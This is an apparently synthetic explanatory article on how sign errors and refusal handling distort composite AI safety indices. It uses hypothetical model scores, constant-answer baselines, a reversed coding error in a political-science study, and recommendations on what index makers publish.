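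| Model | WMDP accuracy | Share of harmful requests handled safely | Knowledge added | Knowledge inverted | Knowledge omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Heron after unlearning | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.625 | 0.825 | 0.95 |
| Heron with weak refusals | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.425 | 0.175 | 0.10 |
| Random guesser | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1.00 |
| Heron refusing everything, letters read from logits | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 1.00 |
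| Heron refusing everything, refusals marked wrong | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If an index adds the knowledge score, unlearning lowers the index, which exposes the sign error. Weakening the model's refusals lowers the index under all three conventions, so it can't reveal a wrong sign on knowledge. It would reveal a different mistake, such as entering a compliance rate as a refusal rate. An index maker therefore needs to run the check on every component.

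The rule is that the index "must not fall", because a correct index doesn't always rise. Under the product rule, for example, a model that refuses everything has no risk before or after unlearning, so its index stays the same.

This check needs only a spreadsheet. Running real models through the whole scoring process would also catch errors in the score-conversion code, but retraining usually changes more than one thing. For instance, unlearning also lowered Yi-34B's MMLU score by 2 points. An index that included both MMLU and a dangerous-knowledge test would need to separate the two effects.

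Outsiders can sometimes work out the signs without the index maker's code. If an index is a fixed weighted average of *n* tests, then

Index = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

where each *x* is a test score and each *w* is an unknown weight or constant. Complete scores for *n* + 1 models are usually enough to solve for the weights, so a six-test index would take seven models. Rounding makes it sensible to use more. The method fails if the index drops missing results for some models, as HELM Safety's published average did with Gemini's BBQ score. It also can't recover weights from letter grades that experts assign by judgement.

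### Random guessers and models that always refuse

A random guesser is a useful test case, but it can mislead an index maker who expects a useless model to rank low. In the table, the guesser ranks below Heron when the index adds the knowledge score and above Heron when the index inverts it. Someone who found the second result absurd might switch from the correct sign to the wrong one.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* similarly points out that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 could help design weapons. Whether a weak model belongs at the top depends on what the index is for, so the index's makers should write down where they expect the guesser to rank before they calculate anything.

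Weak models can also do well on behaviour tests because they are incompetent, even when the signs are right. In *RSI Arena*, the base model from which the agents' training started has good scores on MASK and FORTRESS because it seldom answers coherently. On StrongREJECT, where lower is safer, it refused 61% of harmful requests and scored 16.9. Three trained models refused 54% to 64% but scored between 31.4 and 43.6, because more of their answers to the remaining requests were useful.

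The score of a model that refuses every question shows how the index handles refusals. The last two rows of the table both describe such a model, but its inverted score is 0.625 if the researchers read the answer letters from the logits and a perfect 1.00 if they mark refusals as wrong answers.

Trying a model that always gives the same answer can also expose a poor scoring rule whose sign is correct. R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, asks models whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets

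F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

With π = 0.527, the constant answer scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the results on safe and unsafe records, would be only 0.5.

### A reversed sign that passed peer review

A wrong sign can also get past expert reviewers if the result seems plausible. In 2012, the *American Journal of Political Science* published a study by Brad Verhulst, Lindon Eaves and Peter Hatemi that linked psychoticism to conservative views. Psychoticism here is a personality trait associated with tough-mindedness and risk-taking, and a high score doesn't mean someone is mentally ill.

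*Erratum to “Correlation not Causation”* (Verhulst, Eaves and Hatemi, 2016) corrected the study in January 2016. Retraction Watch, a website that reports on corrections and retractions, quotes the erratum's explanation that the interpretation of the political attitude items was "exactly reversed". Higher scores meant more liberal answers, so people higher in psychoticism were more liberal. The study had also reversed its results for neuroticism and social desirability, the tendency to claim flattering qualities.

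The mistake began in the codebook for a 2010 study by Verhulst, Hatemi and Martin. Their *Corrigendum to “The nature of the relationship between personality traits and political attitudes”* (2016) explains that the codebook gave the opposite of the data's actual coding. Three later papers repeated the error, including the 2012 study and one from 2015. Hatemi and Verhulst's *Correction* (2015) fixed the 2015 paper by stating that higher values meant more liberal attitudes.

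According to the corrigendum, none of the papers' researchers or reviewers thought the result conflicted with earlier work. Some psychoticism questions, such as whether a person would like others to be afraid of them, suggested authoritarianism, which tends to go with conservatism.

The questionnaire check wouldn't have found this error, because reversing every attitude item leaves each item's correlation with the rest unchanged. Steven Ludeke, then a student at the University of Minnesota, noticed the mistake because he had recently read many other papers on the topic.

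The researchers argue that the error doesn't affect their main conclusions, which concerned the size and source of the link, not its direction. Ludeke told Retraction Watch that the errors still mattered because the correlations were unusually large and other researchers often cited them. The researchers' defence would be weaker for a safety index, which is meant to show which models are safer. A reversed knowledge score could also seem plausible to reviewers if it placed newer, better-defended models near the top.

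### What an index should publish

Outsiders can check an index most easily if its makers publish the component scores and a short record for each test. An entry for WMDP might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Raw score and direction | Biology accuracy, *a*; higher means more hazardous knowledge |
| Transformation | 1 − *a*, applied once to the raw score |
| Refusals and unusable answers | Letters read from logits, so the model can't refuse |
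| Weight | One sixth of the index |

How unusable answers are counted can matter as much as the sign. On InjecAgent, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an AI agent, Wang and colleagues found that some models gave valid outputs only part of the time, at rates as low as 38.7%. They calculated each score two more times, counting every invalid output first as safe and then as a successful attack. If a model with a 38.7% valid-output rate resisted 80% of attacks in its valid outputs, its true resistance rate could be anywhere from 31% to 92%.

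Index makers should also publish the ranking with and without the hazard-knowledge score. In a simple average with fixed scales, if including the score makes two models swap places, the one with more dangerous knowledge should drop. In the FUSE calculation, including the inverted score moved DeepSeek-V4-Pro down, as expected. Adding the raw score moved it up, so a reader comparing the two rankings would notice the wrong sign.

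### What current indices publish

Current indices publish some of this information. The Center for AI Safety states the overall direction of its Risk Index, but its newsletter doesn't give each test's raw direction, its transformation or the treatment of refusals.

*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* states that higher scores are better on the jailbreak and honesty tests on Concordia AI's platform. The post gives no formula for the Risk Index and refers readers to the full report. SecureBio avoids the problem by keeping biological ability in a separate index.

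The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) has a published methodology, but experts assign the grades by judgement, so an outsider can't recalculate the effect of one hazard-knowledge score. A record for each test would also help prevent conflicts like the one between VCT Refusal's definition and its scores.

HELM Safety is the easiest to check because all five of its components are scored in the same direction and their scores are public. None of these indices appears to publish rankings both with and without a hazard-knowledge score, though HELM Safety has no such score.
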